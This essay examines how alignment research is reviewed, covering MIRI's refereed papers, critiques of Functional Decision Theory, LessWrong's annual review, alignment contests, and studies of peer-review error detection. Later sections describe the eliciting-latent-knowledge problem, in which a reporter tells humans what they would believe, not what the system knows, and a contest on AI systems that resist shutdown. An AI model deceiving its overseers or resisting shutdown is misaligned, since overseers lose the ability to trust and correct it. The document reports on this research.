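### Correct theorems and a faulty proof

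Open Philanthropy published the reviews in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The paper on a program for reasoning about proofs was received best. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also warned of a gap that non-experts might miss. The paper was motivated by software that checks its own updates, but the authors did not seem to have built the proof-checking component such software would need.

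"Inductive Coherence" describes a way to assign probabilities that eventually respect logical relationships. If two statements cannot both be true, for example, their probabilities will eventually add to at most 1, even before anyone proves the conflict. One academic wrote that "the theorems seem correct" but found the results uninteresting. The algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, and someone who stops it early probably can't tell how far the current probability is from its final value. The other academic wanted a natural example in which this method worked and earlier ones didn't. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and offered one. Some earlier methods treat arithmetic's infinitely many induction axioms as independent, so those methods give zero probability to all the axioms being true together.

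The third paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), had a more serious problem. The paper is about a learner that has to make predictions long before it sees the results. The learner has a list of forecasters and must work out which of them to trust.

Adding up each forecaster's errors doesn't work as a way to compare forecasters, as the paper shows with a series of fair coins. The learner predicts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and learns nothing about a coin until it has made all its predictions about it. The best forecast is always 50%, which loses 1/4 per prediction under squared error. A gambler who always predicts heads loses nothing on heads and 1 on tails. But the latest coin accounts for about nine tenths of all predictions so far. Whenever it lands heads, the gambler's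 average loss is at most 1/10 per prediction, so the gambler looks better than the forecaster who always says 50%.

The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions made after the result of the previous comparison has arrived, so in this example it scores them at most once per coin. The gambler's average loss is then 1/2 and the sensible forecaster's is 1/4, so the gambler eventually falls behind.

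One academic reviewer found several gaps in the proof that EvOp works. For instance, the authors had a bound on the probability that a random total reaches any number fixed in advance, but they applied it to a number that depended on the random results. That isn't valid in general, because the number could be the total itself, which the total is certain to reach. The reviewer suspected that the authors could fix the proof "with considerable effort".

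Soares, who had said he would be "quite surprised" if the reviewers found serious technical flaws, conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, a co-author, posted clarifications of two other steps that the reviewer had questioned, and the authors updated the paper. Soares's reply doesn't mention the misuse of the bound, for which the reviewer had suggested a fix.

Only one of the paper's three reviewers, an academic, found these gaps. The other academic complained of hand-waving but didn't name a faulty step in the proof, and the foundation's adviser called the technical quality reasonable.

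### When the reviewers were wrong

The two academics also disagreed about earlier research. One wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody else had considered unbounded delays. The other listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback, including a 2013 paper by Joulani and colleagues whose main theorem, according to the reviewer, allows unbounded delays. Garrabrant and colleagues have since cited another paper from that list, but they still describe Joulani and colleagues as assuming bounded delays.

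That reviewer also made a mathematical mistake. A forecaster's regret is its total loss minus that of the best forecaster on the list. The reviewer believed that the 50% forecaster's average regret vanishes in the coin example, but it doesn't under the posted paper's definition. Suppose the list also includes a gambler who always predicts tails. Whichever way the latest coin lands, one of the two gamblers has lost at most 1/10 per prediction, while the 50% forecaster has lost 1/4. The 50% forecaster's average regret is therefore at least 0.15 after every coin. The reviewer had apparently averaged each gambler's losses before choosing the best gambler. Soares missed the mistake too, and wrote that he agreed with "pretty much all" of the review.

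Soares did catch another mistake. The first academic had asked why the authors ignored a standard method that gives less weight to forecasters with larger total losses. Soares answered that the coins were designed to defeat exactly that method, which would put nearly all its weight on whichever gambler had just been lucky.

Some complaints about running time missed the purpose of the work, because MIRI wasn't trying to write usable software. Its starting point was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer can carry out, so Soares counted even a doubly exponential algorithm as progress. But one academic had anticipated this defence and called it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the original question came from a lack of it. Soares's answer explains why the theorems might be a useful first step, but they still offer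 little guidance about a reasoner that has to stop early.

### The proof changed and the summary stayed

The reviewers also checked how MIRI described its results to the public. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) announced that, "in a specific technical sense", one of the new algorithms eventually gives the "right" probabilities for any predictable subsequence. The academic who had found the gaps in the proof wrote that this "surely sounds impressive" but doubted that it was a correct interpretation of the theorem.

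The theorem applies only if the list contains a forecaster whose predictions are the best possible for that subsequence. Suppose the true chance of an event is always 10% and the best forecaster on the list always predicts 11%. The theorem then guarantees nothing, although most people would call the sequence predictable. Garrabrant and colleagues state this limit clearly in their introduction. In the announcement, the only indication of it is the phrase "in a specific technical sense", which makes the sentence a mild overstatement.

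One of the foundation's advisers questioned another sentence in the announcement, in which MIRI had written that the axioms of probability force a reasoner to assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any statement it could in principle deduce. The adviser replied that this is true only of distributions that respect all the logical relationships between statements. Soares called this "a good point" and said he had meant that kind of distribution.

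The reviews improved the proof but not the public description of it. Both sentences are still in the announcement, although MIRI could have changed them when it edited the page to replace "uniform coherence" with the newer name "inductive coherence".

### AI risk and the grant

The foundation's advisers were more sceptical about AI risk than about the mathematics. One wrote of the proof-checking paper that we "probably don't live in a world where this particular problem is an issue", because advanced systems would mostly reason by rules of thumb. Another found logical uncertainty very interesting but "not obviously safety-related".

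An adviser also pointed out that inductive coherence does not make a reasoner safe. A system can satisfy the definition and still be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. Conversely, a system that misses some patterns could be safe if it is appropriately uncertain.

Soares replied that a rule of thumb approximates some method, and probably won't work well if that method can't work. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning. Reviewing the proofs more carefully would not have settled that question.

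Overall, the foundation judged the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the combined output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, a third of the annual sum it had considered. Its reasons for the grant included doubt about its own assessment, MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date.

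In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It attributed the increase largely to one very positive review of logical induction, by an unnamed machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical.

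The verdict on MIRI therefore depended heavily on which papers and reviewers the foundation happened to have. The 2016 review included no outside report on logical induction, which combined the aims of the two papers that the reviewers found unexciting. Soares had also listed a paper on a game theory problem and given it a better than 40% chance of a "good" from outside reviewers, but it was not among the five results reviewed.

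### A decision theory that "outperforms" its rivals

Soares also co-wrote the paper that the philosophy journal rejected, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). In it, he and Yudkowsky propose a rule for making decisions and claim that it gets agents more of what they want than either standard theory. The standard theories are causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which other people or machines may also compute when they predict the agent. The agent asks which output of that function would lead to the best result, counting its effect on those predictions.

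The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box.

| Choice | If the opaque box is full | If it is empty | Average over many agents |
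|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, agents who take only the opaque box leave with far more on average than those who take both, and functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking only that box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because that gets an agent $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Which theory does better depends on whether we compare kinds of agent over the whole experiment or acts once the boxes are in place.

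Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the problem is fair because the predictor rewards a choice any agent can make. They would call the problem unfair if it rewarded agents for the reasoning behind the choice.

### The referee's report

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper, recommended letting the authors resubmit after major revisions. The journal's editors rejected it because it had already gone through one round of revision and still had serious problems. Schwarz published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* and explained why he thought the theory was wrong.

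Schwarz called some of the recommendations of functional decision theory (FDT) "insane". According to FDT, someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed in the first place. Schwarz objected that the person is already being blackmailed. But he did not count his disagreement as a reason to reject the paper, since published papers rarely convince him.

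His objections to publication were more technical. FDT requires an agent to imagine that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from such an assumption. If the function recommends taking one box, we can suppose that it recommends two and derive that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares had called this an open problem but had not explained how to calculate the probabilities their theory needs.

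Schwarz also found an apparent overstatement in the authors' claim that they could adapt a representation theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. The theorem derives a decision rule from more basic conditions on an agent's preferences. Schwarz argued that FDT breaks the first two conditions of Joyce's theorem. One requires that supposing an act makes it certain. But if we suppose that FDT recommends refusing to pay blackmail, the blackmailer probably never makes a demand, so the agent probably never refuses.

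He also asked what makes a problem fair. The paper's boldest claim covers only problems in which the outcome depends solely on what the agent does or would do. A causal decision theorist would answer that Newcomb's problem fails this test, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Until somebody defines "fair" independently of the theory, nobody can use "outperforms" to summarise a theorem.

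Finally, Schwarz complained that the paper did not mention two close forerunners, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. The copy now online lists Gauthier among the people with similar ideas, but not Fisher.

The LessWrong user who shared the report in *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)* declined to reply on the blog because of "his confusion about the theory". One commenter on the blog argued that most of the cases in which FDT does worse are impossible, since a perfect blackmailer would never threaten someone who was going to refuse. Schwarz answered that he had meant very reliable blackmailers, not perfect ones. A LessWrong user suggested that someone facing blackmail might be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz was sure that he was real, and saw no argument in the comment for why the circumstances leading to the threat should matter. These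 replies challenged his view of rational choice but mostly didn't address his complaints about missing definitions and literature.

### MacAskill's critique and the replies

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote another critique at the suggestion of the researcher Carl Shulman, who hoped it would help explain why academics and forum users disagreed. MacAskill (2019) apologised that *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* was sloppier than a philosophy paper, but he posted it on LessWrong, where the theory's defenders could answer him directly.

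In MacAskill's main example, an agent must take one of two boxes. Left contains a bomb that will kill the agent, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases simulated the agent, predicted that it would take Right, and therefore put the bomb in Left. She left a note explaining this. MacAskill argued that FDT recommends Left, and that no theory should recommend certain death to save $100.

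As in Newcomb's problem, the verdict depends on when we measure success. Before the prediction, an agent committed to taking Left has one chance in 10²⁴ of dying and otherwise saves $100, which is a good bet unless it values its life at more than $10²⁶. Once it has read the note, taking Left is plainly worse.

One commenter noticed that MacAskill had not said what the simulated agent sees. His example works against the theory only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb. If the simulation shows no bomb, the agent can follow the rule "take Left unless it contains a bomb". The simulated agent then takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves that box empty. In the rare case where the predictor makes a mistake, the real agent sees the bomb, pays $100 and lives.

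MacAskill had a similar complaint about the theory itself, which depends on whether the predictor and the agent run the same algorithm. He doubted that there is always a fact about this. For example, a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one doesn't may be computing different answers, or writing the same answers in a different notation.

Another of MacAskill's objections seems weaker. He imagined a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT would then probably recommend taking both, which he thought undermined the theory's motivation. But a Scot who decides to take both boxes is still a Scot, so the prediction doesn't change and the Scot gains $1,000. FDT gives the better answer here even if we compare kinds of agent.

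The most useful exchange was about the claim that FDT "gets the most utility". MacAskill found at least five meanings of this in the paper, including success over a lifetime, success when a problem is repeated, and success in possible worlds other than the agent's own. Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, replied that FDT was partly meant as an umbrella term. He recommended looking at updateless decision theory, a related theory that chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior, meaning its probabilities before it learns anything about its situation. This makes the claim precise but also nearly automatically true, because the theory is judged by the same measure it uses to choose policies.

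MacAskill misread the proposal when he objected that even this measure gave absurd advice. He thought that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and preferred hummus, would still have to choose avocado. Demski explained that a policy can depend on what the agent learns. If the prior gives avocado a 60% chance of being the favourite, always choosing avocado picks the favourite 60% of the time, while tasting both and choosing the better one always does. But MacAskill could hardly have learned this from the paper, which he said did not mention the criterion.

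Schwarz and MacAskill both suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares had confused the question of which act is rational with the question of what kind of agent it is best to be. Schwarz accepted that an engineer designing an agent might care about its success over a lifetime, and MacAskill thought causal decision theory could answer both questions separately. Demski's reply suggests that forum readers were mostly interested in choosing good policies, so the academics were partly criticising FDT for failing at a task its defenders cared less about. But Yudkowsky and Soares invite that criticism by presenting FDT as a theory of rational choice and comparing it directly with the standard ones.

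The online abstract still includes the claim that FDT achieves more utility than its rivals, without an explanation of how to measure it. A companion paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus", had more success with journals. Soares and Benjamin Levinstein presented it at a workshop in 2017 and edited it for *The Journal of Philosophy* in November 2019, according to MIRI's *Revisions*, an incomplete list of papers that changed substantially after release. The list has no entry for the paper that Schwarz refereed.

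## The LessWrong annual review and prizes for criticism

Every winter, LessWrong users review posts that are one to two years old, so a theorem posted there gets another chance to be checked. This review happens on a regular schedule, whereas Schwarz refereed a paper because a journal asked him to, and Open Philanthropy recruited academics because it had a grant to decide. How much the review helps depends on whether reviewers check what the theorem shows or only consider how useful they found it.

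### One number per post

Users vote before and after a month of written reviews. According to *Are we full of bullshit?*, a vote should indicate how important the post was as an intellectual contribution. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, which fits the formula n(n + 1)/2. With 45 points, a user can give one post a 9 or 45 posts a 1 each. Each user has 500 points, enough for eleven votes of strength 9, and the site scales down the votes of anyone who spends more. One user complained that only very active readers could use up so many points.

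In the final count, the organisers also multiply each vote by the user's "strong vote" power, which grows with karma.

Suppose a reader learned a lot from the toy theorem about honest forecasts but thinks its title is false. The reader has to combine both opinions into one number. A high score therefore doesn't show whether voters believed the title, disagreed with it but liked the post anyway, or never thought about it. An overstated title can even raise a theorem's score, because a bolder claim inspires more follow-up work and so makes the theorem look more important.

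The organisers say the review is meant to catch mistakes. They argue in their announcement that fields stay grounded in reality when they can check their claims, and they cite mathematics, which has formal validation, as one of the best at this. They run the review because most writing on LessWrong has no such check. Formal validation can check a proof but not whether the theorem's title matches what was proved, so a mathematical post needs this kind of review about as much as an essay does.

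Written reviews could fill the gap, since voters must at least skim them before finalising a vote, but there aren't many. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, published in February 2026, reports that users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts written in 2024. Only 196 posts, about one in 25, got a review and a positive vote total. The reviews came from 94 people and the votes from 363, of whom 135 voted on six or more posts. The organiser who announced the results said that one review had influenced their own voting, and that not many reviews did.

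### Thirteen reviews of formal posts

The Alignment Forum's list of top-rated reviews, *Reviews (All Years)*, gives some idea of what reviewers write about. In September 2025 it showed the opening lines of about a hundred reviews. Thirteen of these were recognisably about posts that prove a theorem or set out a mathematical framework, and they covered nine posts from 2018 to 2021. In the table, a review counts as being about assumptions or wording if its opening discusses what the mathematics assumes, what follows from it, or whether the title or summary describes it correctly. The other openings are mostly about how important, clear or personally helpful the post was.

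| Subject of the post | Reviews | About assumptions or wording |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2 | 2 |
| Coherence arguments | 3 | 2 |
| Decision theory without an explicit utility function | 2 | 1 |
| Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning from imprecise hypotheses (two posts) | 2 | 1 |
| Cartesian frames, a model of what an agent can control | 1 | 0 |
| Utility functions that refer to things in an agent's own model of the world | 1 | 0 |
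| A definition of defection in games | 1 | 0 |
| The good regulator theorem | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 6 |

Six out of thirteen is better than a sceptic might expect. One reviewer of Shah's post on coherence judged its main point proven but its title "arguably less true", separating the formal result from its verbal summary. In the review of infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory's own author gives as the strongest objection an apparent conflict between one of its principles and the preferences people actually have. By contrast, a reviewer of Cartesian frames mainly described a new philosophical perspective on life.

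None of the thirteen openings reports an error in a proof. One reviewer was impressed by Wentworth's theorem on regulators, though they admitted lacking the mathematics to judge it. The review also prompted Turner to rewrite a post, but it did not catch the wrong percentage in the rewritten version.

The count is too small to support a percentage, and counting differently would change it. Three more reviews discuss posts that are only partly formal. Two are about the same post, which summarises an informal argument about an idealised method of prediction, and the third is about a post with what its reviewer calls a "semiformal" definition of optimization. All three challenge the reasoning or the claims made for it, so including them would bring the total to nine out of sixteen. A review can also discuss assumptions after its opening lines, and a list sorted by votes leaves out reviews that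 few people liked. Several of the thirteen reviews are by the posts' own authors. Very few people do this work. Vanessa Kosoy wrote at least two of the six, and the organisers singled out Kosoy again in 2026 for "holding down the fort".

Reviewers sometimes object to a post's title. One agreed with a post called "Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc" but thought the title was too strong. If a neural network needs far more unlabelled parameters than a probabilistic program to solve the same problem, the program may well be easier to understand, even though neither comes with labels. Several commenters had already made the same complaint. The objection applies to formal work too, and would have fit most of the theorem titles that caused trouble on the forum.

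### One line of dissent

If a review of a winning post earns at least 10 karma, LessWrong shows a line from it wherever the site features the post. For example, the page listing each year's best posts shows a line from a review in which Wentworth disagrees with a post on AI control that was a leading candidate in the previous round. An organiser advised critics to put their most important argument in the first sentence.

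This works well for correcting overstatement, because people who see only the title would also see the correction. For the toy theorem, the line could be "True only if the forecast can't affect the event." But it helps only with winning posts, about 50 a year.

Even a hostile first review helps a post reach the final vote, so a user proposed letting reviewers mark a review as critical, which would stop it counting towards eligibility. An organiser replied that a new review also puts the post back on the front page, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it.

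In January 2026 the organisers extended the reviewing period because the leading posts were not getting enough scrutiny. In *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review*, they asked for in-depth reviews, "especially critical ones". They wrote that, ideally, authors would fix notable errors by the end of the review. But people disagree about what counts as an error, and some errors are hard to fix, so the organisers settled for making sure later readers see the disagreement.

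The next review is due in December 2026. LessWrong has opened every round since 2019 between November 21 and December 5, and on that schedule the new one covers posts from 2025. The resampling theorem that Gillen and Harwood refuted would be eligible, but a post needs two positive votes to reach the reviewing stage. Users occasionally nominate a post because they think it is bad and want a retrospective, but few people vote for a theorem they know to be false. The post will most likely drop out in the first two weeks without a review, which would not harm the ranking but would leave the page uncorrected.

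### Paying reviewers

LessWrong has also paid for reviews. Raemon (2023), one of the organisers, listed the rates in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*. A review that gave some detail about why the reviewer liked or disliked a post earned $50, and a good-faith attempt to evaluate the post, or significant new information about it, earned $100. Prizes totalled $4,425 as of January 23, 2023, and the largest for a single review was $200.

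Raemon offered $300 to $1,000 for a very comprehensive review of a top-ranked post, covering its details and its place in the wider field. Nobody had written one during that year's reviewing period. The money may have been too little. Gillen and Harwood needed about 20 hours to find the flaw in the resampling proof. For that much work, a $100 prize pays $5 an hour and a $1,000 prize pays $50. One commenter, a student without a job, called $100 for a couple of hours' work "a pretty big deal", but few students can check a theorem that quickly.

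Reviewers won prizes for effort and information, whether or not they found a fault. In the following year's review, six of the first ten prizes went to people reviewing their own posts. Authors often know best what they would now change, and *The LessWrong 2022 Review* encouraged advice on improving posts that were useful but poorly argued. But someone else is more likely to find an overstatement that the author has missed for two years. The December 2025 announcement doesn't mention prizes for reviewers.

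### A trial of in-depth reviews

In 2021, Shimi, Collman and Perret tried something closer to a journal's review process. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, they describe their project as reviewing the forum's posts to learn what peer review in the field might look like.

They devoted one review to "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", a post by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that contains no theorem. An OOM is an order of magnitude, so +12 OOMs means a trillion times more computing power. Kokotajlo imagined that this much had appeared by magic and described five kinds of AI people might build with it.

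The reviewers engaged with the details. One of Kokotajlo's examples was a scaled-up version of AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, that would learn to play a whole library of games. One reviewer remembered that people had shaped AlphaStar's rewards by hand, which would make human labour a bottleneck. The three reviewers checked, found that AlphaStar had learned from records of human games, and reported that this solved at least part of the problem. They also asked why another example involved "GPT-7" rather than GPT-8 or GPT-9, and complained that a crucial step depended on a linked post that Kokotajlo hadn't summarised.

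However, they misread the main claim, thinking the post's relevance depended on whether anyone could soon obtain a trillion times more computing power. Kokotajlo, commenting under Raemon's post, replied that it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a trillionfold increase would be enough for transformative AI, and the post raises that to 80%. The extra 30 percentage points have to go somewhere between zero and twelve orders of magnitude. Unless the forecaster puts them all above six orders of magnitude, the chance that six would be enough also rises, and so does the chance of such AI arriving soon. Kokotajlo admitted having assumed that readers knew the forecasting model behind this argument, and wrote a separate document to explain it after talking to Shimi.

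Raemon agreed that the reviewers had characterised the post unfairly, but still valued their work on the examples and was considering a prize of $400 to $1,000 for it. After reading another review, by the user nostalgebraist, Raemon felt they understood the post's main point for the first time. Kokotajlo didn't recognise that point as the main one, though he agreed with nostalgebraist that the five examples needed more support. Raemon then wondered whether the idea was nostalgebraist's own.

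An invited referee can misread a paper just as badly, as MIRI's reviewers did. Here, though, the author replied in public, so anyone weighing the review can see where it went wrong. The episode still suggests that overstatement is hard to detect. A reviewer has to understand the claims in a summary before judging whether they are too strong, and three careful readers working together misunderstood the claims in a post written in plain English.

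### Would forum reviewers read the details?

In January 2023 LessWrong's organisers invited alignment researchers to treat the annual review as a test run for a dedicated alignment review. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts that year. The organisers listed Rohin Shah among those who had wished for more reviewing in the field, but Shah replied that his opinion was more mixed.

Shah had often complained that alignment work was confused or lacked arguments for its claims. But reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which seemed unlikely. Shah expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing, and predicted, without much confidence, that they would engage poorly with the details. Commenters on the two forums didn't seem good at this either, and the typical commenter knew too little machine learning to judge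 a technical machine learning paper. Buck Shlegeris, another researcher named in the invitation, largely agreed.

One reply pointed out that reviewers don't have to make fewer mistakes than authors, only different ones. Shah accepted this correction but kept the prediction. Another commenter suggested a form modeled on academic refereeing, with separate sections for a work's importance and its details. Shah answered that academic referees put most of their effort into the details. On importance, they usually just confirm that the paper addresses a problem the field already cares about and adds something new. Alignment researchers don't agree on which problems matter, so reviews using the form would tend to focus on importance at the expense of details.

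An organiser guessed that detailed reviews might be most useful soon after publication, and broad ones two years later. The theorems discussed so far fit that guess fairly well. Christiano found the weakness in Cohen's bound when he opened the discussion under the announcement, and Gillen and Harwood, who wanted to improve the resampling proof, broke it within about two months. In the annual review, Wentworth made a valuable criticism of Turner's whole approach but didn't check the arithmetic. Shah was therefore roughly right about the annual review but too pessimistic about forum readers in general, who do engage with details when they have the right background and their own reason to need the result.

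Shah also pointed out that much detailed criticism already happens in private. Shah gave feedback to authors directly and estimated that publishing it would take perhaps ten times as much work, because a public review has to make sense to people with very different backgrounds and Shah would hold it to a higher standard. Like a referee's report, private feedback can lead an author to correct an overstatement before readers see it, but it doesn't help readers if the author ignores it.

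In an earlier exchange, Shah raised a different worry, that a ranking by one group of researchers would mislead newcomers about another group's work. Shah compared this to biologists deciding which physics papers to publish. Someone objected that people should be free to evaluate ideas on their merits and answer bad ones with counterarguments. Shah replied that counterarguments take a long time, and that many more people would read a review's ranking than a dispute in the comments. Shah's worry is a good reason not to rank theorems by importance across rival schools. It is a much weaker objection to a review that only checks whether a paper's title matches its theorem, because researchers who disagree about a theorem's importance can still agree on its assumptions.

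### Contests

The largest sums went to contests for new work. The AI Alignment Prize, which Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano launched in 2017, accepted work on any part of the alignment problem. Its first top award, $5,000, went to Scott Garrabrant for classifying the ways a measure can stop tracking what it is meant to measure. Corrections of other people's theorems were also eligible, but the best-known winners offered new ideas.

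The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, came closer to rewarding criticism with its 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The system may know that the diamond is gone, although the picture looks fine to the diamond's owners. The problem is to train a "reporter" that answers questions with what the system knows. Training can easily produce one that instead says what a human watching the camera would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people can check them, so ordinary training data can't distinguish between them.

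The researchers used a format they called builder and breaker, in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible situation where it produces the wrong reporter. For example, a method that favours the simplest reporter fails if imitating a human is simpler than translating the system's knowledge. One such case, however unlikely, is enough to defeat a proposal. Entrants took the builder's role, and the center awarded prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 to 32 of the 197 proposals it received.

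A participant named Akash praised this format in a review that Raemon reprinted, but objected to the worst-case standard and preferred to rank proposals by how much they lower the chance of disaster. The worst-case standard does make a claimed solution much easier to test, because a breaker needs only one counterexample and nobody has to agree on probabilities. Although the counterexamples tested proposals thoroughly, Akash reported widespread confusion about what a solution would achieve. People asked whether eliciting latent knowledge was the whole alignment problem, and whether the reporter would itself have to be superintelligent and so need aligning too.

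The AI Alignment Awards, a contest held in 2022 and 2023, offered prizes for progress on two problems, AI systems that learn the wrong goal from their training and systems that resist shutdown. The winners included an early version of Thornley's proposal to give AI systems incomplete preferences. The proposal drew on the same point about completeness as Thornley's attack on the coherence theorems, so the contest rewarded an idea that came out of correcting a formal claim. But the prize was for the design, and the correction had appeared on the forum without a prize. The bounty on natural latents likewise offered money only for a proof.

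## How well referees catch errors and overstatements

Forum reviews have no measured detection rate, but medical researchers have measured one for journal referees by planting errors in manuscripts.

### Errors planted in medical papers

In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and two colleagues reported a test of how well referees catch errors. They inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential referees. The 221 who replied found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor making referees sign their reports changed the number found.

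In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues gave 607 journal referees three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On the first paper, referees found an average of 2.58 major errors, or 29%. The researchers trained some of the referees between papers, but the average rose only to 3.0 by the third paper, and training accounted for little of that rise. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of such training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

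A referee may notice an error without reporting it, so these figures could be too low. For example, a referee who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the others. But referees who didn't reject the paper reported fewer errors than those who did. Biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, was the error referees reported most often. Over 60% of those who rejected the paper reported it, compared with under 40% of the rest.

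Journals often use several referees. If three referees work independently and each finds 29% of the errors on average, together they find 64% (1 − 0.71³) if all errors are equally hard to spot. They find less if some errors are harder to spot than others, because all three will tend to miss the same ones.

The number of errors caught also depends on who referees the paper. Callaham found that referees whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as those rated poorly. Similarly, in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's papers, only one of three readers found the gaps in a proof.

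### Overstated conclusions

Medical researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that makes results look better than they are, for example by claiming that a treatment caused an improvement when the study could show only a correlation. Spin is the closest medical equivalent of an overstatement, because the data can be correct while the conclusion goes too far.

One group of researchers compared the submitted and published versions of 128 articles about treatments, which appeared in BioMed Central medical journals between 2011 and 2013. Referees had pointed out spin in 70 of the manuscripts, and authors completely deleted two thirds of the examples. But in 97 of the 128 articles, the referees failed to identify spin in the conclusions of the abstract, the part that most people read. Referees also asked for spin to be added to 19 articles, and the authors complied in 11 cases.

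Reviewers may do better when asked to look for spin. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder, has to publish a report on every project it pays for. Its reviewers can't reject a report, so they concentrate on whether it is sound and whether its conclusions match its results. Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports*, found that reviewers or editors had commented on spin in 55 of 64 reports. In 15 of these, the comments were about extending results to people or treatments the study hadn't covered, which is much like dropping a theorem's assumptions. Authors revised 38 of the 55 reports in response and gave a good reason for not revising another nine.

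The study counted reviewers' comments, not planted errors, so it doesn't give a detection rate. It was also lenient about what counted as a correction. One reviewer asked the authors to mention in the abstract that another factor might explain their result. They mentioned it only in the discussion section, but the study still counted the comment as addressed.

The corrections also mostly failed to reach the journal articles about the same projects. The reviewers' comments could have applied to 44 articles, and 27 of these contained the same spin. It appeared in 63% of articles accepted before the review and 58% of those accepted after it. The review often came too late, since 58 of the 64 projects already had at least one article accepted or published. Similarly, with MIRI's announcement, the reviewers' comments improved the proof, but the public description stayed the same.

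### Two committees, one paper

In 2014, NeurIPS ran its first test of whether two committees would make the same decision about a paper, giving 166 submissions to both. The committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the experiment.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, the year it accepted the power-seeking paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less about the best papers. One committee picked 29 for special presentations and the other picked 25, with only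 three in common.

Acceptance at NeurIPS is therefore fairly weak evidence that a second set of referees would approve of a paper. But most of the disagreement doesn't seem to have been about errors. When the organisers asked the people in charge of the disputed papers why the decisions differed, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four of the disputed papers for a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. An overstated title would be unlikely to count as a fatal flaw, since an author can easily change it.

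The experiment also can't detect overstatements that both committees missed, because those papers count as agreement. For example, if every referee ignored titles, the committees would never disagree about them.

In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist on which authors report whether their own abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions, and whether they have stated every assumption behind their theoretical results. The referees' form had a question about limitations but no separate one about whether the abstract matched the results. Referees also rated their confidence from one to five, and the descriptions of the three lowest ratings all include not having carefully checked the mathematics or other details.

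### How mathematicians referee

Refereeing should work best in mathematics, because a reader can in principle check the whole argument from the page. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, interviewed 95 people, nearly all of them journal editors, and collected about 100 technical referee reports. Most papers get one referee, because checking a proof takes too long to ask two people. Interviewees said it takes eight to ten hours on average, and some had spent 50.

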